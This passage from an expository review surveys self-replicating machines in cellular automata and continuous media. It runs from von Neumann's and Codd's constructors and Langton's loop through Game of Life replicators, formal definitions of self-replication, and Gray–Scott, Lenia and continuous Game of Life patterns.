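Laing's guess drew on a paper that von Neumann did finish, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). It deals with components that give the wrong output with a fixed probability, whatever their inputs. Von Neumann showed how to organise them so that the whole is more reliable than its parts. In one method, called multiplexing, many lines carry copies of each signal, and after every stage a set of majority elements corrects scattered errors before they accumulate. This works only if the components' error rate is below a certain limit.

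The same paper describes a scheme for handling digital information in an analogue device. Burks suggested comparing this scheme with the continuous model, which would have had to do something similar.

### Threshold units that copy exactly

In October 2026 Charles Norton built self-replicating networks from McCulloch–Pitts units and used the proof checker Rocq to prove that they work (*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*). Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights of −1, 0 or 1, adds the results and a fixed whole number, and outputs 1 if the total is zero or more.

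One large, fixed network has the same function as the rule of a cellular automaton. The networks that replicate are stored inside it as data. The fixed network has a ring of storage banks, each with its own tape. A bank holds a stored network as a list of records, one for each two-input unit. Each record gives the unit's weights, its fixed number, and the addresses of its inputs and output. The fixed network evaluates one record at every step.

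Norton's constructor has 143 records and follows von Neumann's scheme. It reads a description from its tape and writes the described network into the next bank. Then it reads the description again, copies it onto the next tape, and transfers control to the new network. Given its own 3,150-bit description, it builds a copy of itself. If the banks have room for exactly 143 records, one generation takes 1,064,635 steps. Copies accumulate until they fill the ring, after which each new copy replaces an old one.

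The constructor can build and copy but cannot do general computation, so Norton also designed a universal computer of 17,598 units. It takes up 36,080 records when stored in the ring. It runs a program of 27 instructions and replicates in the same way, though a generation takes about 96 billion steps.

Copying is exact because the totals are whole numbers. A unit's output changes between totals of −1 and 0, so if the switching point is halfway between them, any disturbance smaller than 1/2 has no effect. Replacing every unit with an odd number *r* of copies, each of which reads all the copies of its inputs, raises this margin to *r*/2. Norton calculated how much random noise the stored computer can tolerate and still complete a generation exactly with probability above 0.999. For normally distributed noise, the standard deviation can be up to 0.050 with single units, 0.148 with three copies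 and 0.247 with five.

Extra copies are less effective against the errors in von Neumann's 1956 paper, where a unit's output can flip no matter how clear its total is. They help only if the error rate is below a limit, and the limit is lower for units with more inputs. The computer has units with 256 inputs. When it runs directly, outside the ring, the method is reliable for error rates below about 0.0007. Above 1/512, or about 0.002, adding copies makes some of these units almost certain to fail.

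Norton's limit applies to this way of adding copies, not to noisy units in general. Splitting the largest units into smaller ones would raise the limit to 0.023. These calculations assume errors in different units are independent, and Norton leaves open how much noise the networks could survive if errors were correlated.

The result shows that threshold units are enough for exact self-replication and universal construction. This agrees with Laing's view that the neuron model posed no great logical difficulty. Norton notes that earlier theorems already implied that such networks exist, but the paper adds a working design with exact sizes.

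Norton's units have no fatigue and can fire at every step. His networks also have no space in von Neumann's sense. A record can use any location in the working memory by its address, whereas a cell on the grid interacts only with its four neighbours, and a machine on the grid has to extend an arm across the surface to build. Norton's constructor doesn't have to find room for its offspring, because it clears the next bank and builds there. It is therefore still open whether a neuron with threshold 2 and fatigue period 6 could supply most of the states of a 29-state cell. The networks also use zeros and ones in discrete time steps, so they provide no evidence for (X).

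## Replicators on the grid after von Neumann

Von Neumann planned a continuous model but never developed it, and for decades most theoretical work on self-replication used cellular grids. That work started from his cellular machine, a pattern of 29-state cells that reads a tape and builds its offspring through an extendable arm. Later designers wanted to know how much simpler a replicator could be. Each simplification made it more important to ask at what point the grid's rule, rather than the machine, does the copying.

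### Codd's eight states

In 1968 Edgar Codd, the computer scientist who later invented the relational database, cut the number of states from 29 to 8. According to *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), a post on the mathematics blog cp4space, the work began with a bet in a pub.

Codd drew on the physiology of nerves in his design. Signals travel along data paths, which are lines of "core" cells with "sheath" cells on either side. A signal is a cell in one of the states 4 to 7 followed by a cell in state 0, and it moves one cell per step. Where a path branches, a copy of the signal goes down each branch. The signal 7 0 followed by the signal 6 0 lengthens a path by one cell.

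The machine copies itself much as von Neumann's does. It extends one path over a tape to read it and turns the marks into signals. These signals steer a second path, the construction arm, back and forth over an empty area, where it sets cells. A last signal starts the new machine, and the arm withdraws.

Codd's design used fewer states than von Neumann's but needed a much larger machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) reports an estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for von Neumann's machine. Codd never laid his out in full, but when Tim Hutton did so in 2010, with slight corrections, it took up about 283 million cells. cp4space cites an estimate of 1,000 years to simulate one copying cycle of this machine. John Devore had already reduced the size to about 95,000 cells in 1973 by adjusting Codd's rule.

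Codd simplified the rule of the grid that the machine runs on. cp4space measures a rule by the number of bits needed to write out its table. Codd's rule takes 25,056 bits, and a 32-state relative of von Neumann's rule takes about 168 million.

### Langton's loop

Self-replicating machines became much smaller in 1984, when Christopher Langton of the University of Michigan dropped the requirement that a replicator also be a universal constructor, able to build anything. Theorists had usually imposed this requirement to exclude trivial cases. In *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, Langton (1984) objected that it also excluded every living thing, since nobody had shown that any organism has this ability. The earliest self-copying molecules almost certainly lacked it.

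He proposed a weaker test, taken from von Neumann's scheme. The structure must direct its own copying and use its stored information twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as data to copy.

Langton derived his replicator from a component of Codd's machine, a closed ring of data path that served as a clock. Signals circled in the ring, and a copy of each left down a side branch. Langton saw that such a ring can store a program. A machine built on it needs no tape, reading head or decoder, because the circulating signals are the building instructions.

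The instructions also have to fit inside the ring they build, and in Codd's system it takes six cells of signal to lengthen a path by one cell. Langton solved this in two ways. He made the ring square, so the machine can build it by carrying out the instructions for one side and one corner four times. He also rewrote the rule so that each signal did more and signals could travel closer together. The resulting instructions consist of six 7 0 signals, each of which lengthens the arm by one cell, and two 4 0 signals, which together turn it left. At three cells per signal, these eight signals take up 24 cells of a ring 28 cells long.

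One copying cycle runs like this:

1. Each circling signal doubles at the junction where the arm leaves the ring. One copy stays in the ring and the other runs down the arm.
2. At the tip, the six 7 0 signals add six cells and the two 4 0 signals make a left-hand corner.
3. The same eight signals come round three more times, and each round adds another side and corner.
4. The arm runs into its own side and fuses with it, which closes the new ring. Signals colliding at the new junction produce two further signals, and the two loops then come apart.
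5. The signals that entered the new ring go on circling there, so the offspring has its own instructions.
6. The parent puts out an arm from its next side and begins again.

The loop therefore executes its instructions four times for each time it copies them. A full cycle takes 151 steps. A loop with free space on every side can produce four offspring. Once its neighbours surround it, it stops reproducing and becomes a static shell, so a colony consists of a rim of reproducing loops around a core of static ones. The number of reproducing loops grows in proportion to time, and the total number of loops grows with the square of time.

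The whole structure has 86 cells and was the first non-trivial replicator that anyone had specified completely and run. In exchange, Langton gave up universal construction and universal computation. A loop can build only loops, though a designer can make a larger one by lengthening the sides and adding 7 0 signals to match. Langton made Codd's signals individually stronger "at the expense of making them collectively less general".

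### Smaller loops

| Design | States per cell | Size in cells | Universal constructor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann (1952–1953) | 29 | 50,000–200,000 (estimate) | Yes |
| Codd (1968), as built by Hutton | 8 | about 283 million | Yes |
| Devore (1973) | 8 | about 95,000 | Yes |
| Langton (1984) | 8 | 86 | No |
| Byl (1989) | 6 | 12 | No |
| Reggia and colleagues (1993) | 6 | 5 | No |

John Byl removed the loop's inner sheath, leaving four cells of instructions inside eight cells of sheath. His loop copies itself in 25 steps, but it cannot be lengthened, because no other set of instructions works. James Reggia and colleagues then removed the outer sheath as well. Cotler and colleagues credit them with a replicator of 5 cells in a 6-state grid, while cp4space describes a 6-cell loop in 8 states by Chou and Reggia. These appear to be two designs from the same line of work.

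Shrinking the replicator further leads to a single cell. Edward Fredkin found a two-state rule under which one marked cell turns into several separate marked cells, but under that rule every pattern copies itself, including, as cp4space notes, a photograph of Fredkin. Langton had already dismissed such cases because the transition "physics" reproduces the cell, and the cell does nothing. A 5-cell loop lies between Langton's 86-cell loop and Fredkin's single cell. It still sends signals round a circuit, but the rule's table does much more of the copying per cell, so size alone is a poor measure of progress.

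### Loops with programs, and loops that evolve

Other designers started from Langton's loop and restored abilities it had left out. Gianluca Tempesti built loops that carry and execute an attached program. Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd built a loop-like machine that can both replicate and carry out any computation. Chou and Reggia used a population of loops to solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Each new loop inherits a partial solution and modifies it during replication. The method works but is inefficient.

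Other researchers changed the copying process itself. Ibáñez and colleagues made loops that replicate by inspecting themselves, as Laing's machines do. Morita and Imai built loops with a reversible rule, under which every state of the grid has exactly one predecessor, so no information is lost.

Langton's loops are all alike, so they have no differences on which to compete, and dead loops occupy their space permanently. In the late 1990s Hiroki Sayama first added a state that dissolves a loop when it can no longer function, which frees its space. In a later version, the evoloop, collisions between loops can alter their instructions and produce loops of other sizes that also copy themselves. Small loops copy faster and tend to take over. This is natural selection acting on heritable variation, but it favours simpler machines, whereas von Neumann's question (E) concerned growth in complexity.

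### Replicators in Conway's Game of Life

All these designers chose the grid's rule to suit the machine. The Game of Life, which John Conway published in 1970, is a harder test because its rule is fixed and very short. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The rule has 18 bits by cp4space's measure.

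Conway and others argued early on that Life must contain self-replicating patterns, but they never published the proofs in detail. Dave Greene, an American enthusiast who has built many Life patterns, guessed that simulating a machine based on their arguments would take a planet-sized computer.

The practical breakthrough was Andrew Wade's Gemini of 2010, a pattern that moves by building a copy of itself elsewhere and erasing the old one. Life's usual signal is the glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally. Earlier construction machines needed a lot of circuitry to decode instructions into volleys of gliders. Wade stored the instructions in the distances between gliders and fed the stream directly to the construction arm.

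Gemini is not a replicator, because there is only ever one of it. In *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013), on the blog b3s23life, Greene wrote that a replicator's total number of copies has to increase over time. On 23 November 2013 he published a pattern that meets this condition. According to LifeWiki's *Linear propagator*, the first version has 290,096 live cells, nearly all of them in gliders, spread over a square almost 15 million cells on a side. After about 237 million steps the pattern returns to its original state, with a second copy 256 cells to the north. In the most compact version, the gliders go round three times in each cycle, twice to build the copy and once to pass on the instructions.

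Each parent has only one child, which then blocks it from having another, so the copies form a growing line in which only the newest can reproduce. Greene argued that the pattern fits the technical definition of a replicator because the parent could copy itself again if someone removed the child. He also said it was not "really a very satisfactory" design. Enthusiasts have never settled whether it counts as a true replicator. Their encyclopedia, LifeWiki, calls it "arguably the first" replicator in Life on the pattern's own page and the "first true replicator" on the page about Dave Greene.

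In November 2018, Adam Goucher announced a pattern that cp4space's *self replicator caught on video* (2019) calls the 0E0P metacell. It can build a copy of itself in each of the four neighbouring positions. It receives a number from 0 to 7 from each neighbour, where 0 means that the position is empty. It combines the four numbers into an index from 0 to 4095 and looks up its new state in a table. If the new state is 0, the metacell destroys itself. Otherwise it builds copies in the empty positions, sends its new state to its neighbours and then destroys itself.

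Each machine thus acts as one cell of another cellular automaton, which the table specifies. Designers had built such "metacells" before, but their blank state was also a machine, so the pattern had to fill the infinite plane. Here the blank state is empty space. When Goucher programmed the table with a suitable rule, he got the first replicator in Life whose fertile copies increase without limit. LifeWiki's *Unit Cell* lists parity-rule replicators, Fredkin's kind, among the patterns this metacell made possible. In Fredkin's own grid the rule itself copies every pattern, whereas here a machine has to build each copy.

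Guillet and Jülicher (2026), in *Continuous Game of Life*, nevertheless write that "no finite self-replicating machine has been found" in the game. They cite no source for this claim, which is wrong. Greene's pattern and Goucher's are both finite. A strict reader can reject Greene's because only one member of the line can reproduce, but that objection does not apply to Goucher's.

### Moore's criterion and its repairs

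Edward Moore proposed the first formal definition of self-replication in 1962. Under his definition, a finite pattern P placed on an otherwise blank grid is self-replicating if, for every number *k*, the grid eventually contains at least *k* non-overlapping copies of P.

The infection grid, where a single black cell spreads to its neighbours, easily meets the criterion. Let P be that first cell. Every cell in the growing patch is an exact copy of P, and the number of copies eventually exceeds any *k*. The criterion places no condition on P itself beyond the number of its copies.

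The definition is also too strict in places. The offspring of Langton's loop can be rotated relative to their parent, and some rules support interesting patterns only against a repeating background. Later authors revised the definition. Alvy Ray Smith required P to be capable of universal computation, which excludes the black cell but also Langton's loop. Lohn and Reggia required P to change shape and allowed rotated copies. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn allowed offspring that differ from the parent, and Adams and Lipson replaced the yes-or-no test with a scale.

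Cotler and colleagues looked for a minimum condition that any non-trivial replicator must meet. Their condition concerns a sequence of at least two different patterns in one bounded region. The number of regions showing this sequence must grow without limit, though the copies can be rotated, reflected or out of step with one another. The starting grid must be simple outside a finite area, so that the copies cannot be placed there in advance. Langton's loop, Byl's loop and von Neumann's machine all meet the condition, but a black cell that stays black does not, because it never changes.

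The condition is weaker than it looks. A glider gun, a Life pattern that fires gliders indefinitely, satisfies it, although gliders do not make more gliders. The formal wording even seems to readmit the spreading black patch, because it requires the patterns in the sequence to differ but does not require them to recur. A cell at the edge of the patch goes from white to black, and the number of such cells grows with the patch. Neither case undermines the main result, which is negative, because a grid that fails a weak condition also fails every stronger one.

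### Grids that compute but cannot replicate

Von Neumann's machine is both a universal computer and a replicator. Cotler and colleagues proved that some grids can host a universal computer but not a replicator.

They distinguish two kinds of universality. A grid is *locally universal* if a finite region of it, which grows with the tape, can run a universal Turing machine. They limit how much computation can go into translating the machine's symbols into cell states and back, because otherwise the translation could do all the computing itself. A grid is *globally universal* if it can simulate every other cellular automaton of the same or lower dimension over the whole infinite grid, using a block of cells to represent each simulated cell.

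Their counterexample is a one-dimensional automaton with "non-talking heads". Each cell has a tape symbol, an arrow and room for a Turing machine's head. A head reads, writes and moves as usual, and when it leaves a cell it marks the cell with an arrow in the direction it went, so its own trail always points towards it. A head halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points away from it, since either another head or the designer must have put that arrow there. Two heads also halt if they become adjacent.

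One head on a clean tape is a universal computer, so the automaton is locally universal. Replication fails for two reasons:

- The rule moves heads but is meant never to create one.
- A head can never reach the starting position of the next head on either side, so it cannot recruit others from further away.

Anything that changes over time needs a head. A finite starting pattern can reach only a limited number of heads, so the number of working copies is also limited.

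Every general-purpose programming language has quines, programs that print their own text, but they don't contradict this. A head in this automaton can run a quine and cover the tape with copies of it, but each copy is inert because there is no new head to run it. A quine reproduces the description and relies on an existing machine to do the printing. The self-copying programs that researchers have evolved in simulated computers such as Tom Ray's Tierra also rely on an existing machine, because the processor that executes them is part of the environment.

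### Three classes in strict order

According to Cotler and colleagues, every globally universal automaton contains a universal replicator, and every automaton that contains one is locally universal, but neither converse is true.

The non-talking heads show that local universality is not enough for a replicator. Reversible automata show that global universality is more than a replicator needs. Tommaso Toffoli proved that every automaton can be simulated by a reversible one with one more dimension, so some reversible automata contain von Neumann's machine. But no reversible automaton is globally universal. Suppose one simulated a rule that blanks the entire grid in one step, starting from a pattern that repeats across the grid. A repeating pattern of fixed size has finitely many possible states, and a reversible rule never merges two of them, so the automaton must eventually return to its starting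 state. The simulated grid would then have to go from blank back to its original pattern, which the blanking rule does not allow.

One step in the ordering is partly a stipulation. Nobody has a full definition of non-trivial replication, so Cotler and colleagues require any future definition to count the replicators of whatever an automaton globally simulates as the automaton's own. That is reasonable, and Goucher's metacell works this way. The Game of Life is globally universal, so on this view it contained universal replicators even before anybody built one.

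The ordering holds in every dimension only if universal replicators exist in one dimension, and the paper shows that they do by modifying von Neumann's machine. The original builds its copy up and to the right. In the modified version, the arm first moves right by one cell for each symbol on the tape, until it is clear of the tape's end. It then moves down by a fixed amount, so that the copy is level with the parent. All the activity stays in a horizontal strip at most 2,000 cells high. Treating each column of the strip as a single cell gives a one-dimensional automaton with 29²⁰⁰⁰ states, a 2,925-digit number. Smith had found a one-dimensional replicator much earlier, but his rule did the copying directly.

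At the other extreme is Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states, in which a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. It is locally universal, but whether it holds a universal replicator is an open question. The authors conjecture that it does.

### Telling building from copying

Counting copies does not show what made them. A November 2026 paper by Doubrovinski bases a definition on this point, using algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that can produce a pattern. He posed the problem and directed the work, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the definition and most of the proofs.

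An object is a self-reproducer if it meets four conditions:

- **It multiplies without limit.** A region counts as a copy if a short program can derive it from the parent and recover the parent from it, and if the surroundings alone do not account for it. Copies must also have blank cells around them.
- **It divides into a code and a machine.** Random changes to the code show up in the offspring, and random changes to the machine do not.
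- **The code determines the machine**, in the sense that a short program can work out one from the other.
- **The code depends on the machine.** If somebody erases the machine, the code stops multiplying.

The spreading black cell fails the first condition because its cells merge into one patch and never form separate copies. Fredkin's rule meets that condition because it copies every pattern, but it fails the last one because the code keeps multiplying when the machine is gone.

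The second condition calls for experiments on the object, and Doubrovinski shows why observation is not enough. An object consisting of a tape and a machine could give each child either a machine built from the tape or a duplicate of the parent's machine. If the tape correctly describes the machine, the two histories are identical in every generation, and no measurement of them can reveal which process occurred. Damaging the first machine would reveal it, because the children would be sound if their machines were built from the tape and damaged if their machines were duplicated from the parent's.

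He also shows that any measure has to take the grid's rule into account. If a rule copies an object only when the object's machine matches a 100-bit key written into the rule, a random machine has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. This makes the object look highly organised, but all of that organisation comes from the rule.

Some objects that meet the definition do very little. One example is a long string of code that the rule copies whenever a single "catalyst" cell touches it. Doubrovinski grades such cases by the simplest machine that could replace the original and still keep the object reproducing. For the catalyst, this is one cell. But a very short program might find a complicated machine by trying every candidate, and the measure would then rate von Neumann's machine as trivial too. He therefore proposes measuring the length of the shortest proof that some machine works. A search can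 confirm that a machine has made a thousand copies, but not that it will keep making them for ever, so searching does not shorten the proof. The length does, however, depend on which system of axioms the proof uses.

It is only a conjecture that von Neumann's machine meets the definition. A proof would need a design that specifies every cell and an argument that later generations never collide. The second condition also looks too demanding. If the code region is refilled at random with any of the grid's states, the offspring must preserve the new contents in most cases. Von Neumann's tape uses only two of the 29 states, and a machine that reads zeros and ones cannot copy the other 27. Langton's loop would probably fail as well, because random signals in its ring would seldom build another ring. Restricting the changes to valid tape symbols would remove the problem for von Neumann's machine,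 but probably not for the loop, whose few signals are all used to build it.

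## Self-copying patterns in continuous fields

Programmers often approximate smooth equations with a grid of cells. In *Modelling Cellular Automata with Partial Differential Equations*, Omohundro (1984) asked the reverse question, whether smooth equations can produce a cellular automaton. He said von Neumann had posed this question but never answered it.

### A grid made from smooth equations

Omohundro constructed a system of ten coupled non-linear partial differential equations in two dimensions of space and one of time. The equations can simulate any automaton on a square grid in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. These include von Neumann's automaton, where only four neighbours matter, and the Game of Life.

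A cell in this system is a smooth bump centred on a point with whole-number coordinates. The bump is 0.2 units wide and almost flat on top. Its height gives the cell's state, so a bump about 3 units high stands for state 3. An error of up to 0.1 in the height does no harm.

The ten equations govern ten quantities:

- **N** ("now") holds the present state of every cell.
- **S₁ to S₈** are copies of N, each shifted by one cell in a different direction. The equations can only combine values at the same point, and the shifts bring the states of a cell's eight neighbours to the cell's own position.
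- **F** ("future") holds the next state, in bumps 0.4 units wide.

One tick of the automaton takes one unit of time. During each tick, terms in the equations switch on and off in four phases:

1. N and the eight copies drop to zero. In F, the value at the centre of each bump spreads outwards and pushes any errors to the edge.
2. N and the copies take on the values of F, but only close to each grid point, which trims off the faulty edges.
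3. F drops to zero, and each copy slides one cell in its own direction.
4. F takes on the new state, which a smooth function T computes from N and S₁ to S₈. T contains the automaton's rule.

Small errors could still build up over many ticks. Omohundro prevented this with hysteresis, which makes a quantity settle at one of several fixed values and stay there until a strong enough signal moves it. In phase 4, F starts near zero and T's output is the signal that moves it. If that output is close to 3, F settles at 3.

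A machine designed for a grid therefore works in these equations without redesign. If the bumps can have 29 different heights, von Neumann's universal constructor becomes a pattern of bumps that builds a second pattern beside it. Omohundro worked out the hysteresis for four states and called larger numbers a trivial extension. He also left several constants unspecified and omitted the proofs, which he thought easy but not very enlightening.

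The result supports half of von Neumann's statement (X), that a grid and a continuous medium offer about the same possibilities. At least one continuous medium can do whatever a grid can.

Omohundro's model is probably not the one von Neumann had in mind. Von Neumann expected equations of the diffusion type, and none of Omohundro's has a diffusion term. The grid is also built into the equations, because the functions that trim the bumps repeat at every whole number. The medium therefore differs from place to place, and a machine cannot sit between grid points. Omohundro pointed out that extra quantities could replace the equations' built-in dependence on place and time, with a local oscillator to keep time and "morphogens" to mark position, but the morphogens would then have to supply the grid.

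Mathematical analysis helps little with Omohundro's equations, although von Neumann also hoped it would become useful in the continuous case. Omohundro described a starting state that ends up blank if Fermat's last theorem is true and leaves a single bump if it is false, so predicting the outcome requires settling the theorem. He called his equations "somewhat artificial" and would have preferred a "natural" system made of very simple functions. He wondered whether the standard equations of fluid flow might be capable of universal computation.

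### Spots that split

Pearson (1993), in *Complex Patterns in a Simple System*, found self-copying patterns in much simpler equations that have no grid written into them. He simulated the Gray–Scott model, in which two chemicals react and diffuse:

U + 2V → 3V

V → P

V makes more of itself from U, and it also turns into an inert product, P. A steady flow brings in fresh U and washes out some of both chemicals. If U and V also stand for the concentrations, the equations are

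∂U/∂t = D_U∇²U − UV² + F(1 − U)

∂V/∂t = D_V∇²V + UV² − (F + k)V

- The D∇² terms describe diffusion. Pearson let U diffuse twice as fast as V.
- UV² is the rate of the first reaction, which uses up U and adds the same amount of V.
- F(1 − U) is the feed. It pushes U back towards 1, and F sets how fast.
- (F + k)V is the removal of V. The flow carries V away at rate F, and V turns into P at rate k.

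Pearson started with U = 1 and V = 0 everywhere except in a small square in the middle, where he added some V and a little noise. He ran each simulation for 200,000 steps. Different values of F and k produced twelve kinds of pattern. In some of them, spots rich in V grew and divided in two.

Pearson attributed the division to a weakening gradient of U. Spots appear only at settings where the one stable uniform state contains no V, so a large uniform patch of V would die out. A spot therefore needs more U outside than inside. As the spot grows, this gradient becomes too weak to sustain its centre, which reverts to the background and leaves two spots. In Pearson's example, this took about 650 time units, roughly as long as a molecule needs to diffuse across a spot.

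The spots multiply until they fill the space. At some settings, overcrowding then kills all the spots in a region almost at once, and the surrounding spots refill it within a few thousand steps. The pattern never settles down and is chaotic. When Pearson disturbed a copy of the system by about one part in a trillion, the difference from the original grew exponentially.

The simulation's grid does not seem to cause these patterns. Pearson checked some runs with four times as many grid points in each direction, and some with time steps a hundred times shorter, and the patterns were qualitatively the same.

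These equations are non-linear and of the diffusion type, as von Neumann intended, and they produce spots that copy themselves. But a spot contains no instructions. Its size and shape follow from F, k and the diffusion rates, which are the same everywhere. If a spot is knocked out of shape, it should either recover or die, and any descendants will be ordinary spots. Von Neumann's objection to growing crystals therefore also applies to the spots.

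Researchers still use the spots as simple stand-ins for organisms. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) uses them to test a theory of what separates an organism from its surroundings, because they are compact, exchange material with their environment and come from a fully specified equation.

### Making the Game of Life continuous

Other researchers started from the Game of Life and made it continuous. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020), by Bert Wang-Chak Chan, describes how larger and larger neighbourhoods make space continuous, smaller and smaller updates make time continuous, and real numbers replace the two states "live" and "dead".

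Guillet and Jülicher credit Stephan Rafler's SmoothLife (2011) with the first successful rule that works in continuous space and treats all directions alike. SmoothLife replaces Life's cell with a small disk, and the cell's eight neighbours with a ring around the disk. It averages the field over each, and the two averages determine what happens at the centre.

Lenia, which Chan introduced around 2018, needs only one average. Every point has a value A between 0 and 1, and the rule changes it in small time steps dt:

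A ← A + dt · G(K∗A), limited to the range from 0 to 1

K∗A is a weighted average of A over a ring-shaped neighbourhood. The growth function G is positive when this average is close to a preferred value and negative otherwise. The range of averages that produce growth can be very narrow. *Collision-based logic in Lenia and its composition boundary* (Gupta, 2026) gives the settings for Lenia's best-known pattern, a glider called Orbium. With these settings, the field grows only where the average is between about 0.133 and 0.167. Orbium moves forward because the field grows along its front edge and shrinks along its back.

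Chan (2020) asked whether self-replicating patterns exist in Lenia. *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity* (Faldor and Cully, 2024) lists reproduction among the behaviours Chan's searches found, along with movement and the emission of smaller patterns.

Lenia is less continuous than it looks. Guillet and Jülicher report that its gliders tend to become unstable and vanish as the time steps shrink towards zero, so unlike Pearson's spots, they depend on the steps. Limiting A to between 0 and 1 also makes the rule change abruptly at those limits. This could have left Lenia's continuous equation without solutions, but *Existence of Life in Lenia* (2022) shows that it has them. A 2021 version without the abrupt limit has gliders in continuous time, though their shapes are different.

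In Lenia, a compact pattern that holds together is usually called a soliton. Exactly what counts as one is among the basic questions that *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space* (Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) lists as still open.

### Conserving matter

Lenia's rules can freely create and destroy matter, and its gliders often vanish or explode into a space-filling pattern when they touch something. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by conserving matter. It keeps Lenia's growth function but uses it to attract matter instead of creating it. Matter moves towards places where the function is higher, but spreads out where it is already dense. At each step the program moves the contents of every cell to a small square and shares them among the cells that the square overlaps, so the total never changes. Randomly chosen rules mostly produce compact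 patterns in Flow-Lenia, but empty or spread-out ones in Lenia.

Conservation also makes copying harder, because a pattern must collect as much matter as it already has in order to double. In some of their simulations, Plantec and colleagues added food that the patterns can turn into mass.

The patterns can also inherit properties. Each piece of matter carries its own set of numbers, which determine how strongly each part of the rule affects it. When matter with different numbers arrives in the same cell, the rule picks one set at random, with better odds for the set that arrived with more matter. Different "species" can therefore share one world and convert each other's matter. But the rule itself does the copying, so a shapeless puddle would pass on its numbers in the same way as a complex pattern.

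In Faldor and Cully's work, inheritance takes place outside the field. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm stores a recipe for each pattern, with 3,072 numbers for the starting state and 45 for the rule. It varies the recipes, runs them, and keeps the best one of each type. This is a good way to find varied patterns, but the patterns themselves never copy a recipe.

### A cell that divides

Guillet and Jülicher's continuous Game of Life (2026) has one main equation:

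∂L/∂t = Γ(M, N) − L

- **L** is the "life" field, a number at each point of a plane.
- **M** is the average of L over a small neighbourhood, with nearby points counting most. It corresponds to whether a cell in Life is live.
- **N** is the same kind of average over a neighbourhood three times as wide, and corresponds to the number of live neighbours.
- **Γ(M, N)** is the target, a number between 0 and 1 towards which L moves at each point.
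- **−L** is decay. Where the target is zero, L fades away.

The target is high only when N is close to a preferred value, which depends on M:

| Local state | Preferred N | Range of N where the target exceeds about 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (M well below 0.5) | 0.23 | 0.215 to 0.245 |
| Occupied (M well above 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.61 |

Life's rule has a similar asymmetry, because it is easier for a live cell to survive than for a dead one to become live.

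With these settings, L forms compact patterns that Guillet and Jülicher call cells. Each has a nucleus, where M is high and N can vary widely, and a thin shell, where M is low and N stays close to 0.23. In the gap between the nucleus and the shell, N is too high for growth, and outside the shell it is too low.

A cell divides when it stops being round. It stretches, the nucleus splits, and the shell pinches in two between the halves. At some settings, the nucleus splits but both halves soon die. If the preferred N in occupied areas rises from 0.35 to 0.38, the cell stays round and becomes a dormant "egg".

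A stretched cell has two lines of mirror symmetry. It **glides** when it loses one of them, so that its front and back differ. If it loses both, it travels in circles. Two gliders that collide may stop and divide.

A cell vanishes when N moves out of the range that supports it, because the target drops towards zero and L decays. Nothing grows back because empty space is stable.

Cells can divide in two and three dimensions. In one dimension, nothing can pinch a cell from the sides, so it splits only when something outside disturbs it.

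Without a limit, the cells fill the available space. Guillet and Jülicher therefore added a fixed stock of resource, which growth uses up and decay returns. In one version, the target is multiplied by r, the fraction of the resource still available. When the resource is scarce, the cells divide until r falls to about 0.987, then stay stretched, just short of dividing. The original hand-tuned settings were thus within about 1% of the boundary between growth and no growth. With the resource limit, a growing population reaches this boundary without tuning.

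The model can also be read as chemistry, which brings it close to the equations von Neumann planned. L is then a slowly changing substance that does not diffuse, and M and N are concentrations of fast-diffusing signal chemicals that L produces through a chain of reactions. If L makes both signals directly, the cells do not glide and never divide completely, but a chain of four steps is enough for complete division.

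All the cells follow the same settings, so offspring inherit nothing specific to their parent. Guillet and Jülicher plan a separate article in which each cell has its own heritable settings, which could mutate.

### A printer with one file

Cotler and colleagues argue that patterns that copy themselves by splitting are trivial replicators. They were writing about Lenia, before the 2026 model appeared, but their two arguments also apply to that model.

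Cotler and colleagues conclude from the size of Lenia's patterns that they are more like Lenia's elementary particles than structures built from parts. The patterns are roughly as wide as the neighbourhood over which the rule averages, which is the smallest scale at which anything in Lenia interacts. Orbium, for example, starts from a square 20 cells wide and has a neighbourhood 26 cells across. Guillet and Jülicher's cells have a nucleus and a shell, but the rule fixes both, so they cannot be put together in another way.

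The other argument is that splitting produces only one type of object. Cotler and colleagues compare this to a printer that can only print the one file loaded in it, unlike a copy machine, which can copy any document.

Dividing blobs produce only more blobs, which is a good reason not to treat them as small versions of von Neumann's machine. But this limit cannot be the whole problem, because Langton's loop also builds only loops, and Cotler and colleagues accept it as non-trivial. The more important difference is that the loop carries its own instructions, which a designer can change without changing the rule. A Gray–Scott spot carries no instructions, so getting a different kind of offspring means changing the equation.

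Some definitions of self-reproduction don't require instructions. Doubrovinski mentions one proposed in soft-matter physics, under which an object reproduces itself if the number of copies grows exponentially while building blocks are plentiful. Dividing blobs could meet this definition at first, but crowding soon slows them down. Pearson's patterns spread at a roughly constant speed, so once the middle is full, the number of spots grows only with the square of time.

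Unlike von Neumann's machine, the blobs also maintain themselves, compete for resources and die, and each half of a dividing blob already works when it forms, as the halves of a living cell do. They are easier to start, since Pearson needed only a noisy square, whereas every cell of von Neumann's machine has to begin in exactly the right state. This makes the blobs more useful for thinking about how copying might begin, although they have no heritable instructions and so cannot evolve.

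### Could Lenia hold a universal replicator?

Cotler and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that a universal self-replicator can be built in Lenia or one of its natural variants. They view Lenia's patterns as particles, so the replicator would presumably be a large machine made of many of them. The conjecture is interesting only for smooth rules with small time steps, because Lenia generalises Life and its coarsest rules include Life itself, where Goucher's replicator already exists. Omohundro's construction does not settle that case either, because Lenia has no built-in grid or clock to keep the parts of a machine in place.

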